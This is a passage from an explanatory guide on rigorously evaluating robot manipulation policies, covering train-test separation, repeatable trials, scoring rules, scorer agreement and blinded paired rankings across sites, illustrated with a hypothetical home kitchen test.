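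A useful statement of how near the test is to training compares the two one factor at a time. For example, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that its training camera positions came from the same range as those in the LIBERO-Plus camera test, although the policy never trained on the test's starting states. It also reports a separate experiment with camera positions outside the training range. The kitchen team could similarly report that its training counters were 86 to 92 centimetres high and that five of the 30 test counters were higher. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also recommends reporting the number and hours of robot recordings in each stage of training, and the share of data that doesn't come from robots.

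### Searching the training data

Sites are the easiest to check. The team compares the 30 addresses with its log of where it recorded demonstrations and asks residents whether anyone has ever recorded a robot there.

To check whether the objects were new, staff can photograph everything on the counters after the trials and use image-search software to find the most similar objects in the training recordings. A person then decides whether each match is the same product, a similar one or a false alarm. Figure checked its toys, towels and bedding only against the training data for those tasks, so they may have appeared elsewhere in its data.

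*SRPO* (2026), a paper on language models, describes a search for any run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared in both a test problem and the training text. The search flagged three of 500 problems in one mathematics test, and a manual check found that the matches were only common phrases. An eight-token search would miss short robot instructions such as "clear the counter," so the kitchen team should search for each whole instruction and for rewordings of it.

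A search can also show that a surprising instruction is not new. Jiang and colleagues reversed a block-stacking instruction in SimplerEnv, then searched 53,192 BridgeData V2 demonstrations for both versions. They found the official order in 41 demonstrations and the reversed order in 30, so the reversed instruction was nearly as common.

### Holding material out

Developers who plan a test early enough can keep some material out of training from the start. If they instead split finished recordings at random, recordings from the same kitchen end up in both the training and test sets. They should hold out whole sites, with everything in them.

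The objects that testers hold out of training determine what the test can show. If they hold out individual objects, such as certain mugs, they can test whether the policy handles a new mug. To test whether it handles a new kind of object, they have to hold out a whole category, such as all glassware. A robot that never trained on glass will probably handle it worse, so a company that doesn't want to sell such a robot can train a second copy without glassware just for the test.

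EBench divides individual object models, surface textures and instruction wordings into two pools, one for training and one for testing. It compares three sets of trials: 130 that resemble the training data, 154 with new objects, and a test set of 510 with new objects, new backgrounds, new wordings or all three together.

| Policy | Like training | New objects | Test | Test rate ÷ first rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
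| π0.5 | 44.9% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 0.91 |
| π0 | 41.3% | 32.3% | 34.4% | 0.83 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 33.1% | 20.8% | 27.6% | 0.83 |
| X-VLA | 28.3% | 22.7% | 24.7% | 0.87 |

Success rates drop by four to seven percentage points from the first set to the test. For π0.5, the drop is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs of the first set. All four policies failed more than half of the trials that resembled their training, so new objects and backgrounds explain only a small part of their failures. The ratio in the last column can also make a weak policy look better than it is. X-VLA keeps a larger share of its success rate than π0 but succeeds less often in every set.

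These results concern new examples of familiar things. Each new object belongs to the same category as the one it replaces, and the policies had practised all 26 tasks. The test trials are public, so developers can use them to tune their models even without training on them.

The trials themselves must also keep test conditions separate from training. ManipArena lists new test objects for every task, such as orange and purple buttons for a task of pressing buttons in order, but the ten button trials use only the four training colours. According to its own summary, the final trials contain truly new objects in only seven of the 15 tabletop tasks. Readers should therefore check the list of trials as well as the general description.

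### Freezing the policy

Even if a search of the training data finds none of the test homes, someone could still adapt the policy once those homes are known. The team should therefore freeze the model, the prompt and the control settings before it draws any addresses. It should then compute a digital fingerprint of these files, which will no longer match if anyone alters them, and give it to someone outside the team.

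The photographs that residents take of their counters before the visit are also test material, so only the operators who rebuild the scenes should see them. If the engineers had three weeks of pictures from each kitchen, they could practise on the exact messes used in the test.

Test results can also leak into development. *CalVLA* (2026), a study of robot policies' confidence in their own success, kept its test outcomes sealed until the researchers had chosen the final version of their method. The kitchen team should likewise not change the robot after seeing results from the first few homes. If it has to fix a serious fault after the fifth home, it should report the first five separately or replace them with new ones.

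Some adjustments are unavoidable, such as recalibrating a camera after a bumpy drive. The team should allow whatever a customer's installation would include, with the same instructions and time limit in every home. They should log each adjustment with the time and the reason. Even a small change counts as tuning if it responds to the robot's performance in a test home, such as rewriting the prompt because the robot keeps ignoring one family's glasses.

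It is harder to ensure that a model stays frozen when the developer runs it on its own computers. ManipArena sends camera images to each participant's server and receives movement commands in return. This keeps the models confidential, but the organizers can't inspect a model to confirm that it stayed the same throughout, and participants can save the images of the test scenes.

### Training data that outsiders can't inspect

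Many policies start from a model that another company trained on undisclosed data. That earlier training can affect results more than the training a tester can check. When Gao, Zheng and colleagues trained π0.5's design from scratch on the EBench demonstrations, it succeeded in 15.9% of test trials, compared with 41.0% for the version with earlier training. EBench's separation of training and test objects applies only to its own demonstrations. Its objects come from a public library of 3D models, so the earlier training data could have included pictures of some of them.

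A tester can avoid part of this problem by using material that didn't exist when the model was trained. *RoboGaze* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge videos of robots, uses only newly generated, previously unpublished clips. It acknowledges that the instructions and opening images behind the clips came from public datasets, so a model might recognize a scene, but not the robot's success or failure in the new clip. It also records each model's exact version and date so that later readers can check what might have been public by then.

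The kitchen team could do the same by commissioning a few mugs and bowls after the model's release. In each home, the robot would clear some counters holding these and others holding popular products of the same size, shape and material. If it did much better with the popular products, familiarity would be a likely reason.

Residents can usually confirm that nobody has recorded a robot in their kitchen. They can't rule out that the model learned from photographs of the kitchen in an old property listing, and outsiders can't establish that undisclosed training data lacked a whole type of object or task. The team can therefore claim that the robot works in homes that supplied no robot data, but not that it can handle kinds of object it has never seen. The first claim is enough for someone who only wants to know how often the robot will succeed in such homes. A researcher who wants to know why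 one model generalizes better than another also needs to know what data each was trained on.

### A novelty checklist for the kitchen test

The team completes as much of the checklist below as it can before the trials and adds the findings about objects and counters afterwards. The entries are invented.

| Part of the test | New to the policy? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | Yes | No address is in the recording log, and residents report no earlier robot recordings |
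| Counters and lighting | Partly | 25 of the 30 counters are within the training range of heights; nobody measured the light in the training homes |
| Dishes and food | Mostly new items of familiar kinds | Image search found the same product in training for 12% of items |
| Arrangements | Yes | Residents' photographs, which the engineers never saw |
| Instructions | Partly | "Clear the counter" is in the training data, but "clear everything except the fruit bowl" is not |
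| Task | No | The policy trained on counter-clearing in other homes |
| Robot and cameras | No | Same model and mountings as in training |
| Earlier training of the base model | Unknown | The supplier doesn't disclose its data |
| Changes after the draw | None to the policy | The fingerprint matches; the log shows four camera recalibrations |

If the search had found one of the 30 addresses in the recording log, the team would have had to replace that home with the next address in the same stratum. A home with a familiar mug can stay in the test, because people in the target population own popular mugs too. The team should keep the trials that use the familiar mug and report the success rate with and without them.

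## Making trials repeatable and scoring them

With its 30 homes and a frozen policy, the counter-clearing team can start running trials. But two operators could report different success rates for the same robot in the same kitchen if one puts the mugs within easier reach or stops trials sooner. The team needs written rules for setting up, stopping and scoring each trial, so that its results depend as little as possible on who runs them.

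### How much results vary

*RB2* (Dasari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested five learning methods on four tasks in two laboratories. Both laboratories had the same model of robot arm, but their cameras and mountings differed. Performance measures for the same pouring experiment differed by 20% between the two. The paper concluded that absolute scores on such tasks are meaningless and that researchers should compare rankings instead.

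The rankings were fairly similar in the two laboratories. The simplest method, which plans a whole movement from the first camera image, came first or joint first on every task in both, and a reinforcement learning method always came last. The order of the other methods varied more. One came fourth at unzipping a lunchbox in one laboratory and tied for first in the other.

"Meaningless" is too strong a word for the kitchen team, which wants to know how much success varies from place to place. But the 20% may reflect differences between the policies as well as between the rooms, because the vision part of each policy learned from images taken in its own laboratory.

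Operators can change results too. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a service that lets outsiders control its robots over the internet. In their experience, a success rate can swing between 0% and 100% with the same props, task and model. They had three kinds of tester run two tasks. People who had recorded the training demonstrations were the fairest. Newcomers who had only read the instructions got unstable results, partly because they didn't know how widely to vary the objects' positions. The model's developers got the best results. They appeared to place a box at random but favoured spots where earlier trials had succeeded. Yakefu and colleagues call this the "sweet-spot effect".

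Tight control makes averages much steadier, but not the results for single tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on 18 physical tasks in three rounds, with ten trials per task in each round. The overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across the rounds. One policy's success rate at putting objects in a safe had a standard deviation of 23.1 points, which means that two rounds had the same number of successes and the third differed by four out of ten. These policies succeeded in only 4–13% of trials on the published leaderboard, which accounts for some of the overall stability, because a policy that always fails a task gets the same score every round.

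### Three ways to repeat a result

Physical robots can't reliably repeat the same movements, even when running the same policy from the same starting state, because friction, contact and timing vary slightly each time. Even RoboDojo's simulator gave slightly different success rates on three graphics cards of the same model.

Repeating the procedure at a new site means another group follows the same instructions with its own robot and rooms. The two laboratories in *RB2* did this and got different scores.

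Reaching the same conclusion is easier, and the two laboratories largely did so when both found the simplest method best. Yakefu and colleagues make a similar distinction between stability, where a model gets the same score each time, and fairness, where models keep the same order. Two models can both score higher on one day than on another and still keep their order, which is one reason to compare policies in matched pairs.

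For the kitchen test, a second team could draw 30 other homes in the same city and follow the same rules. If the team found a success rate of 52%, compared with 55% in the first test, the result would support the original claim even though no trial was repeated.

### Missing weights and code

Outsiders can't repeat a test without access to the policy. On RoboChallenge, users run the model on their own computers, and the organizers, Yakefu and colleagues, cannot check that it is the one named on the leaderboard. A user could use a different model for each task when the rules call for one general model, or have a person steer the robot. The organizers trust users and encourage them to publish their models and code. ManipArena's models also stay on participants' servers, so nobody can run a policy again once the participant switches the server off.

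RoboDojo has stricter rules. Developers can test privately, but to appear on the verified leaderboard they have to release the model's weights, the training and deployment code, and the settings and instructions for running it. Other results go on a separate list marked as unverified. Each model also has to pass trials with hidden layouts, and the organizers reject an entry if its success rate there differs significantly from its public success rate.

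When a method is published without its code, a rival group that rebuilds it may do so badly. Dasari and colleagues list implementation mistakes among the reasons many claimed improvements are illusory, and they supply working code for the five methods they tested. If the kitchen team can't publish its policy, it could at least leave a copy with the outsider who holds the digital fingerprint.

### Standard objects, shared robots and rebuildable rigs

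The cheapest remedy is a standard set of objects that every laboratory can buy. Everything else can still vary between laboratories, and Dasari and colleagues warn that differences in, for example, how often the robot receives a new command can favour some methods over others.

Another remedy is to test policies on shared robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues describe the Real Robot Challenge, which automatically ran submitted code on eight robots at one institute. The system set identical goals and assigned robots at random, so nobody could count on getting the best machine. *Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) gave remote users access to shared robots and a common training dataset, and tested entries from five institutions with unfamiliar objects, positions and lighting. RoboChallenge started with ten robots of four types. Shared robots spare researchers the cost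 of hardware, but all the tests take place in the host's rooms, and the host has to repair the machines.

A third remedy is a rig that others can rebuild. RoboDojo uses a table inside a curtained frame, with fixed lights and mounts for the arms and cameras. To reset a scene, the operator moves the objects until the live camera picture matches a transparent reference image laid over it. Resetting five objects took 14 seconds on average. A full round of 180 trials took 202 minutes, not counting scoring the videos.

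Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a rig in *UMI-Bench 1.0* for policies that rely on wrist cameras. The operator uses a reference image and a file listing each object's position to place the objects on a transparent board marked in 5-centimetre squares. ManipArena uses the green booth described earlier.

| | Kept the same | Varied on purpose | Evidence that results repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
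| RoboDojo | Table, curtains, lights, cameras, recorded layouts | Tasks, three types of robot | Three rounds with three policies |
| UMI-Bench | Table, robot, wrist cameras, list of trials | Objects, positions, speed of a turntable | No results from a second site |
| ManipArena | Booth, lights, type of robot | Objects, colours, layouts | Asserted for booths at different sites, but not tested |

Sun and colleagues also test tabletop policies on the same four robots that recorded the training data. That removes differences between individual machines, but a customer's robot will not have recorded any training data. The kitchen team should therefore test on a robot that is the same model as the training robots but supplied none of the demonstrations.

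### Whether standardization narrows the test

RoboDojo's simulated tests give some support to the common objection that rigs produce precise results for only a very narrow range of conditions. In the standard scenes, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest progress score of 30 policies, 22.0 out of 100. With random backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects, its score fell to 1.6 and it dropped to seventh place. Spatial Forcing, which had scored 21.3 in the standard scenes, came first with 7.0, so a developer who chose the top policy from the standard scenes alone would have picked the less robust of the two.

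But a rig can include variation if its designers plan for it. Three policies on UMI-Bench averaged 59.6 points with familiar objects and positions, 53.5 with new objects or combinations, 45.3 with new positions or speeds, and 40.2 with both kinds of change. Controlled conditions made it possible to see that new positions or speeds lowered scores more than new objects or combinations did. The rig can't reveal problems that nobody thought to include, such as a cupboard door that swings into the robot's path.

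Yakefu and colleagues don't control lighting or small camera shifts because they think a good policy should cope with them. To support this, they altered one input image in several ways and found that the model's planned movements hardly changed. This is weak evidence, and in the carrot experiment by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, nearly every trial failed once the camera had moved.

The kitchen team can avoid most of this conflict by standardizing its procedure and leaving the kitchens as they are. It should use the same robot, camera mountings, software, time limits and scoring rules in every kitchen. Its results will vary more than RoboDojo's, but much of that variation will come from real differences between homes.

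### Running one trial

Each trial starts with a task card, a page of rules that an operator can follow without knowing how the policy works. The operator checks the cameras, calibration and software version, then sets up the starting arrangement to match a reference image. A computer should choose which image comes next, so the operator can't drift towards arrangements the robot handles well.

Evaluators should set the time limit from the demonstrations, before seeing any test results. RoboDojo sets it at 1.5 times the duration within which 90% of a task's demonstrations finish. UMI-Bench allows the normal time plus some extra for small mistakes, such as a missed grasp.

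The computer that runs the policy also matters. On UMI-Bench, a policy called DreamZero took 1.6 seconds to compute each set of movements on two graphics processors, while π0.5 took about 0.2 seconds on one. DreamZero averaged 15 points at picking cans off a rotating turntable, and π0.5 averaged 71. Wang and colleagues think the delay contributed to DreamZero's lower score. Team members should therefore use the same computer in every home and name it in the results.

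An intervention rule defines what counts as help and how to score a trial in which the robot receives it. To claim that the robot works without human help, the team has to count a trial as a failure if the operator straightens a mug.

The conditions for a safety stop should be equally specific, because a nervous operator will stop more trials than a relaxed one. RoboDojo's staff, for example, can stop a robot that is about to damage the equipment by hitting the table, the frame or itself. The kitchen team should also compare how often each operator stops a trial.

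After the trial, the operator checks that the video and the log are complete. UMI-Bench saves the wrist video, the robot's positions, its commands and the timestamps. A kitchen test also needs a fixed camera pointed at the counter, because a wrist camera may never show a jar that the robot left behind.

### How success and progress scores can mislead

The table gives both the progress score and the success rate for six sets of trials on physical robots.

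| Task | Policy | Progress score (of 100) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three baskets (UMI-Bench) | π0 | 75 | 34% |
| Stack three baskets (UMI-Bench) | π0.5 | 71 | 14% |
| Sort books (RoboChallenge) | π0.5 | 60 | 0% |
| Put a cup on a coaster (RoboChallenge) | π0.5, trained on several tasks | 63 | 70% |
| Sort headphones (ManipArena) | π0.5, trained on all tasks | 73 | 70% |
| Sort headphones (ManipArena) | DreamZero | 66 | 60% |

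A success rate doesn't show how close the failures came. The robot that sorted books earned more than half of the available points but never finished the task, so a developer can see that the last step needs work. The 0% success rate is more useful to someone who wants the robot to tidy their shelves.

Success rates also depend on the score required for a trial to count as a success. ManipArena requires at least nine points out of ten. All six of DreamZero's successes with headphones scored exactly nine, because the robot failed to pull back its arms at the end. If ManipArena had required ten points, DreamZero's success rate would have been 0%, while the π0.5 version would have kept its 70%. In a task with three drawers, the nine-point rule counts a trial as a success even if the robot leaves one drawer open.

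Progress scores depend on how the designers distribute the points. RoboChallenge deducts half a point for every retry, so a robot can complete 70% of its trials and average only 63 points. UMI-Bench scores the final state and ignores retries. A robot that drops a cup, picks it up again and finishes the job can get full marks on UMI-Bench but not on RoboChallenge.

Scoring rules can be ambiguous. In one UMI-Bench task, the robot sorts four mahjong tiles into baskets. The task description gives no placement points for a tile in the wrong basket, but the scoring table allows up to five. A robot that put every tile in the wrong basket would score 20 points under the description and up to 40 under the table.

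Automatic scoring is consistent, but it can be systematically wrong. Gao, Gautam and colleagues describe a system that uses trained models to judge success and reset the scene once the models are more than 95% reliable. They warn that judging errors can bias the success rate and that the reset model influences which starting states occur. Judging errors are most serious when successes are rare. If a robot succeeds in 10% of trials and the judging model misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures, the reported success rate will be 14% (0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 5%).

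### Checking that two scorers agree

In RoboDojo, three people score each video separately without knowing which policy they are watching. Chen and colleagues remove samples with large disagreements and average the remaining scores. The kitchen team should keep such trials, because hard-to-judge trials may differ from the rest.

Two scorers can begin with the same 100 videos. The share on which they agree is easy to calculate but can be flattering, since two people who both mark nearly everything as a failure will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

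κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two scorers agree on 88 of 100 videos, and one marks 57 successes and the other 55, their chance agreement is 0.57 × 0.55 + 0.43 × 0.45 = 0.51, so kappa is 0.76. If the robot rarely succeeds, kappa can be much lower even when the scorers agree on more videos. For example, if they agree on 92 videos and each marks six successes, but only two videos are marked as successes by both, chance agreement is 0.89 and kappa is 0.29.

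For progress scores, the team should look at both the average difference between the two scorers and the typical size of the difference, regardless of who scored higher. If one scorer is consistently six points higher, the two probably read a rule differently; perhaps one gives credit for a mug balanced on the edge of the sink. Large differences in both directions suggest that the rule is vague or the video unclear.

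The scorers then go through their disagreements together, rewrite the rules that caused them and score a fresh batch of videos. Once the rules are final, both people score every trial, including those they scored under older rules, and a third person settles the remaining disagreements. The team should publish the level of agreement between the first two scorers before the third person stepped in. Watching 390 trials of about four minutes each at normal speed takes each scorer about 26 hours.

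### The task card for the kitchen test

The team writes one card for all 30 homes. The numbers are examples, and the team would set the time limit from its own demonstrations.

| Part of the trial | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | Clear the counter as the resident's written instruction asks. Wiping is not part of the task. |
| Items | Before the trial, list every item the instruction covers and where the resident wants it to go. |
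| Starting arrangement | In trial 1, leave the counter as it is. In trials 2 to 13, match the resident's photograph, with each item within 2 cm and facing the same way. |
| Robot's position | Use one of five marks on the floor, which the computer picks at random. |
| Lights and people | Leave lamps and blinds as the residents have them. Residents may stay but may not help. |
| Time limit | One minute plus 30 seconds per listed item. |
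| Help | Don't touch the robot or the items, and don't reword the instruction. Any help ends the trial as a failure. |
| Safety stop | Stop the robot if it touches a person or pet, is about to push something off the counter, or keeps pressing against a cupboard. The trial counts as a failure. |
| Cancelled trial | Cancel only for a power cut or if someone blocks the robot. Log the reason and repeat the trial. |
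| Success | Within the time limit, every listed item is in its place and stays there for ten seconds. Everything else is where it was, and nothing is broken or spilled. |
| Progress score | Listed items in the right place at the end, divided by all listed items. After help or a safety stop, count only items already in place. |
| Noted separately | Damage, spills, retries, items moved by mistake and time taken. |
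| Record | Video from the robot and from fixed cameras on the counter and the sink, plus commands, software fingerprint and operator's name. |

Suppose the instruction is "clear everything except the fruit bowl", and the card lists eight items and gives the robot five minutes. The robot puts seven in place, dropping a spoon and picking it up again, and leaves a jar on the counter. The trial is a failure with 88% progress and one retry. If the robot had put away all eight items and then the fruit bowl, its progress score would have been 100%, but the trial would still have failed.

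Before visiting any homes, two operators should try the card separately in the test kitchen, using the same robot and the same 20 photographs. The team can then compare the operators' set-ups, safety stops and scores, and rewrite any rule the two applied differently.

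## Comparing policies blind across many sites

The task card makes every trial follow the same rules, but differences among the 30 kitchens can still make the worse of two policies look better. Suppose the counter-clearing team's policy succeeds in 70% of trials in easy kitchens and 40% in hard ones, while a rival's succeeds in 60% and 30%. If the team's policy happens to run in three easy kitchens and 12 hard ones, and the rival's in 12 easy and three hard, the team's policy will succeed in about 46% of its trials and the rival's in 54%.

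Standard rigs such as RoboDojo's avoid this by making every site the same. The alternative is to let the sites differ and run both policies at each one.

### Matched pairs and blinding

In a matched pair, two policies run one after the other at the same site, on the same task and from the same starting arrangement. Both policies therefore face the same mix of easy and hard kitchens, so the team's policy, which leads by ten points in each kind, also leads overall. The two trials only have to match each other, so nobody needs to rebuild the scene later or in another city.

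Conditions can still differ slightly between the two trials. The light may change before the second trial, or the first robot may leave a towel crumpled. Testers should therefore use a photograph to restore the scene and randomize which policy goes first.

Testers should not know which policy is running. Developers at RoboChallenge tended to place objects where their robot had succeeded before, and a tester who favours one policy could also let its trials run longer or score them more leniently. Hiding the policies' names removes most of the opportunity for this bias.

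*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), which compares ways of training VLAs, extends the method to five policies. In each block, every policy gets three trials with the same instruction and layout. The operator sees only an anonymous slot label, and the order of the policies rotates. The final comparison had 28 blocks and 420 trials. The researchers dropped five other blocks before scoring because they couldn't reproduce the layouts reliably. Two of the five policies joined later and ran most of their trials on saved layouts, so their comparisons with the other three are less closely matched.

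The study compares two policies with a sign test, which ignores blocks where they score the same and counts how many of the rest each policy wins. If their scores differ in 18 blocks and one policy wins 14 of them, the result is fairly convincing, because a fair coin would split 18 tosses at least that unevenly only about 3% of the time.

### RoboArena's protocol

Atreya and colleagues used matched pairs at seven academic institutions to rank seven general-purpose policies. Every site had the same type of robot, a Franka arm on a movable table, but testers could choose any scene and task. One comparison goes as follows:

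1. The tester asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and sends only the network addresses of the computers that run them.
2. The tester moves the robot or rearranges the objects, then writes an instruction, such as "close the drawer".
3. The tester runs policy A until it finishes or time runs out, restores the scene as closely as possible and runs policy B.
4. The tester gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in a few words.
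5. The server stores the videos and scores and updates the ranking. The tester can change the whole scene before the next pair.

The progress scores and the tester's preference disagreed in 11% of comparisons, often because the scores were equal but the tester preferred one policy. In one case, both robots moved a computer mouse as instructed, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again. A preference can reflect speed and confidence, which a progress score leaves out, though each tester decides how much these qualities matter.

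Testers earn one credit per comparison and can spend it on a comparison of their own policy. The system has kept growing since the first study. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials up to 17 July 2026.

### How accurate the ranking was

In the first study, testers made 612 comparisons. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials (612 × 7). Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress over all these trials, then checked how closely methods that used fewer trials matched this reference ranking. One of these methods was a conventional evaluation with 17 standard tasks and 44 trials per policy.

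| Method | Correlation with the reference | Typical ordering error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional evaluation | 0.69 | 13% |
| Pairs, Elo ratings | 0.90 | 5.7% |
| Pairs, Bradley-Terry model | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| Pairs, model with task difficulty | 0.98 | 1.8% |
| Pairs, average progress | 0.98 | 1.1% |

To calculate the ordering error, the researchers find the largest performance gap between each policy and any policy ranked on the wrong side of it, then average these gaps.

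The comparison gives RoboArena an advantage, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks, scenes and testers as the pairs. The paired trials also make up two-sevenths of the reference data, so the last row of the table compares an average over those trials with an average over a larger set that includes them. The conventional evaluation used other tasks, so its low correlation may show that 17 tasks are too few, or only that they differ from the tasks RoboArena's testers tended to set.

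An independent check would need new tasks and places, drawn from a stated target population by people who took part in neither evaluation. Researchers would run all seven policies on each task and compare both rankings with the results. A check without new data could take the pairs from four institutions and the reference from the other three. That would remove the overlap in scenes, but RoboArena's testers would still have habits in common.

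One very weak policy also inflates the correlations. In *AnyRank*'s reanalysis of a slightly larger set of RoboArena trials (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), six of the seven policies averaged between 35% and 46% progress, while PG-Bin, which often hardly moved, averaged 5%. A method gets most of the available correlation just by scoring PG-Bin far below the rest. Even if it reassigned the other six policies' scores in reverse order, the correlation would still be 0.89. The ordering error is less sensitive to this problem, and RoboArena also does better on that measure.

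### From wins to abilities

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the results of pairs into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Equivalently, the odds that A wins are e^(θ_A − θ_B). If policy A beats policy B in 30 of 40 comparisons, the odds are three to one, so their abilities differ by ln 3, or 1.10. If B beats C in 24 of 36, the odds are two to one and the difference is ln 2, or 0.69. With C's ability set to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. The model then predicts that A would beat C at odds of six to one, or 86% of the time, even though the two were never compared directly.

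When many policies have been compared with one another, no set of ability scores fits every result exactly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the observed results most probable. The Elo system used in chess applies the same formula but adjusts the two players' ratings after every game.

### Adding the difficulty of the task

The Bradley-Terry model treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. Conditions vary in RoboArena, and a task that is far too hard for both policies reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort comparisons into hidden groups of different difficulty and let a policy's strength vary from group to group. The program infers the groups from the preferences, so no one has to label them by hand.

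For RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues use the simpler Rasch model, originally published in 1960 for intelligence and school tests. It gives each task a difficulty β and assumes that

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A policy has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The table shows the model's predictions for policy A with ability 1 and policy B with ability 0, assuming the two trials are independent given the abilities and the difficulty.

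| Task difficulty | A succeeds | B succeeds | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 37% | 13% | 37% | 13% |
| 3 | 12% | 5% | 11% | 4% | 1% | 84% |

On both tasks, "only A" is about 2.7 times as likely as "only B". Dividing one probability by the other shows why:

P(only A) ÷ P(only B) = e^(θ_A − β) ÷ e^(θ_B − β) = e^(θ_A − θ_B).

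When exactly one policy in a pair succeeds, the difficulty of the task cancels out, leaving the Bradley-Terry odds. These pairs therefore show which policy is better.

When both policies fail, the result doesn't show which is better, but it is evidence of how difficult the task is. In the table, both policies fail in 13% of pairs on the medium task and 84% on the hard one. If a task initially seemed equally likely to be medium or hard, a double failure raises the probability that it is hard to about 86% (0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.13)). This evidence is lost in a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties, because double failures and double successes are both recorded as ties.

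Evidence about task difficulty matters because policies don't all face the same mix of tasks. If the model estimates that a task is hard, it lowers a policy's estimated ability less for failing and raises it more for succeeding. In RoboColosseum each comparison had its own task, so only two trials give direct evidence of each task's difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues therefore link the tasks through the tester's rating of each one's difficulty from 1 to 10. Two failures on a task rated 8 raise the estimated difficulty of that task and, slightly, of other tasks rated 8.

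The table also suggests that medium tasks are more useful than hard ones for comparing policies. Half the pairs on the medium task have exactly one success, compared with about 16% on the hard one. To collect 50 such pairs, testers would need about 100 comparisons on medium tasks and more than 300 on hard ones.

### Order among near-equals

A Bradley-Terry ranking always puts every policy in order, even when the data can't distinguish them. Badithela and colleagues found that after 5,106 trials the five leading RoboArena policies were statistically indistinguishable. The data showed only that those five beat π0 and that π0 beat PG-Bin. The method behind the public leaderboard still ranked all seven, and the order of its second to fifth places changed between 2,450 and 5,106 trials.

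Atreya and colleagues had reported high-quality rankings after only 100 comparisons. Both findings can be right, because a ranking that gets the large gaps right correlates well with the reference even if it misorders policies that perform almost equally. A buyer who wants to avoid the worst policy needs far fewer trials than a developer who wants to show that their policy is the best.

AnyRank, a method proposed by Badithela and colleagues, leaves such policies tied. It limits the chance of any wrong ordering in the ranking to a level the tester chooses, which was 10% in their main experiments. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and the simplest safe procedure gives each pair an equal share of the allowed error, or about 0.5%. When AnyRank settles a pair, it reassigns that pair's share to the pairs still open, so later decisions need less evidence. Testers can also check the results at any time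 and stop early without weakening the guarantee. With four RoboArena policies, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as the equal-share procedure to settle every pair. The guarantee assumes that the trials are independent draws from one population of tasks and places, which is doubtful when many come from the same few rooms.

### RoboColosseum's open track

Nguyen and colleagues ran RoboColosseum from 17 September to 28 October 2026. Its open track, in which policies get no task-specific training, had 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. The study used four kinds of robot, but its open-track ratings cover only three: the cheap SO-101 arm, the Franka arm and the two-armed Bimanual-YAM.

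Policies succeeded in 30.7% of trials on tasks that testers rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, and in 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6% to 3.5%. The true effect of difficulty may be smaller, because testers recorded the ratings along with the results and may have rated a task as harder after watching two robots fail. The same bias could affect the Rasch model, which uses the ratings as evidence about difficulty.

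The results by category show that a policy can rank well and still fail most of its tasks. MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in all six categories, such as stacking or opening and closing things. It would score an estimated 58–77% against an average opponent, counting a tie as half a win. But it completed only 6–13% of its tasks, and no system completed more than 13% in any category.

The general-purpose AI models made more progress than VLAs in 394 of 901 comparisons, less in 265 and the same in 242. Blinding was probably weak, because the AI models have to contact their provider's computers before every movement. This makes them much slower than VLAs, so an experienced tester could easily guess which was which.

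To check whether the ranking depended on the sites, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the policies separately in each. For the Franka and Bimanual-YAM robots, the two rankings put about 85% of policy pairs in the same order. For the SO-101 arm the figure was only 59%, and chance would give 50%. Splitting the sites this way is a fairer check than the one in the RoboArena study, because the two halves share no sites or trials.

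### Rankings after fine-tuning

RoboColosseum's other track trains each of the five VLAs on demonstrations of the task, with five tasks for each of the four robots. The table ranks the policies by average progress.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Bimanual-YAM | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
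| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 14 |

Kendall's W summarizes how well such rankings agree, with 1 for complete agreement. If every policy were equally good, each sum would be close to the mean of 12. The squared differences from 12 add up to 38, and for four rankings of five policies

W = 12 × 38 ÷ (4² × (5³ − 5)) = 0.24.

Four random rankings would average a W of 0.25, so the rankings from the four robots agreed no better than chance. The humanoid accounts for much of the disagreement. No policy completed any of its tasks, and without it W rises to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings. Each robot also had its own tasks, so the disagreement may come from the tasks as much as from the robots.

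Open-track rankings predicted these results poorly. On the three robots with rankings in both tracks, 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept their order, compared with about 15 expected by chance. With the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the open track and first after fine-tuning. Five policies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the tracks used different tasks and starting versions of the models.

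The fine-tuning track measures how well a policy adapts to a place, because the demonstrations come from the test site. The open track is closer to a test of generalization. A factory that plans to record its own demonstrations therefore needs fine-tuning results, while a family that wants a robot to work on the day it arrives needs results from the open track.

### Choosing the next comparison

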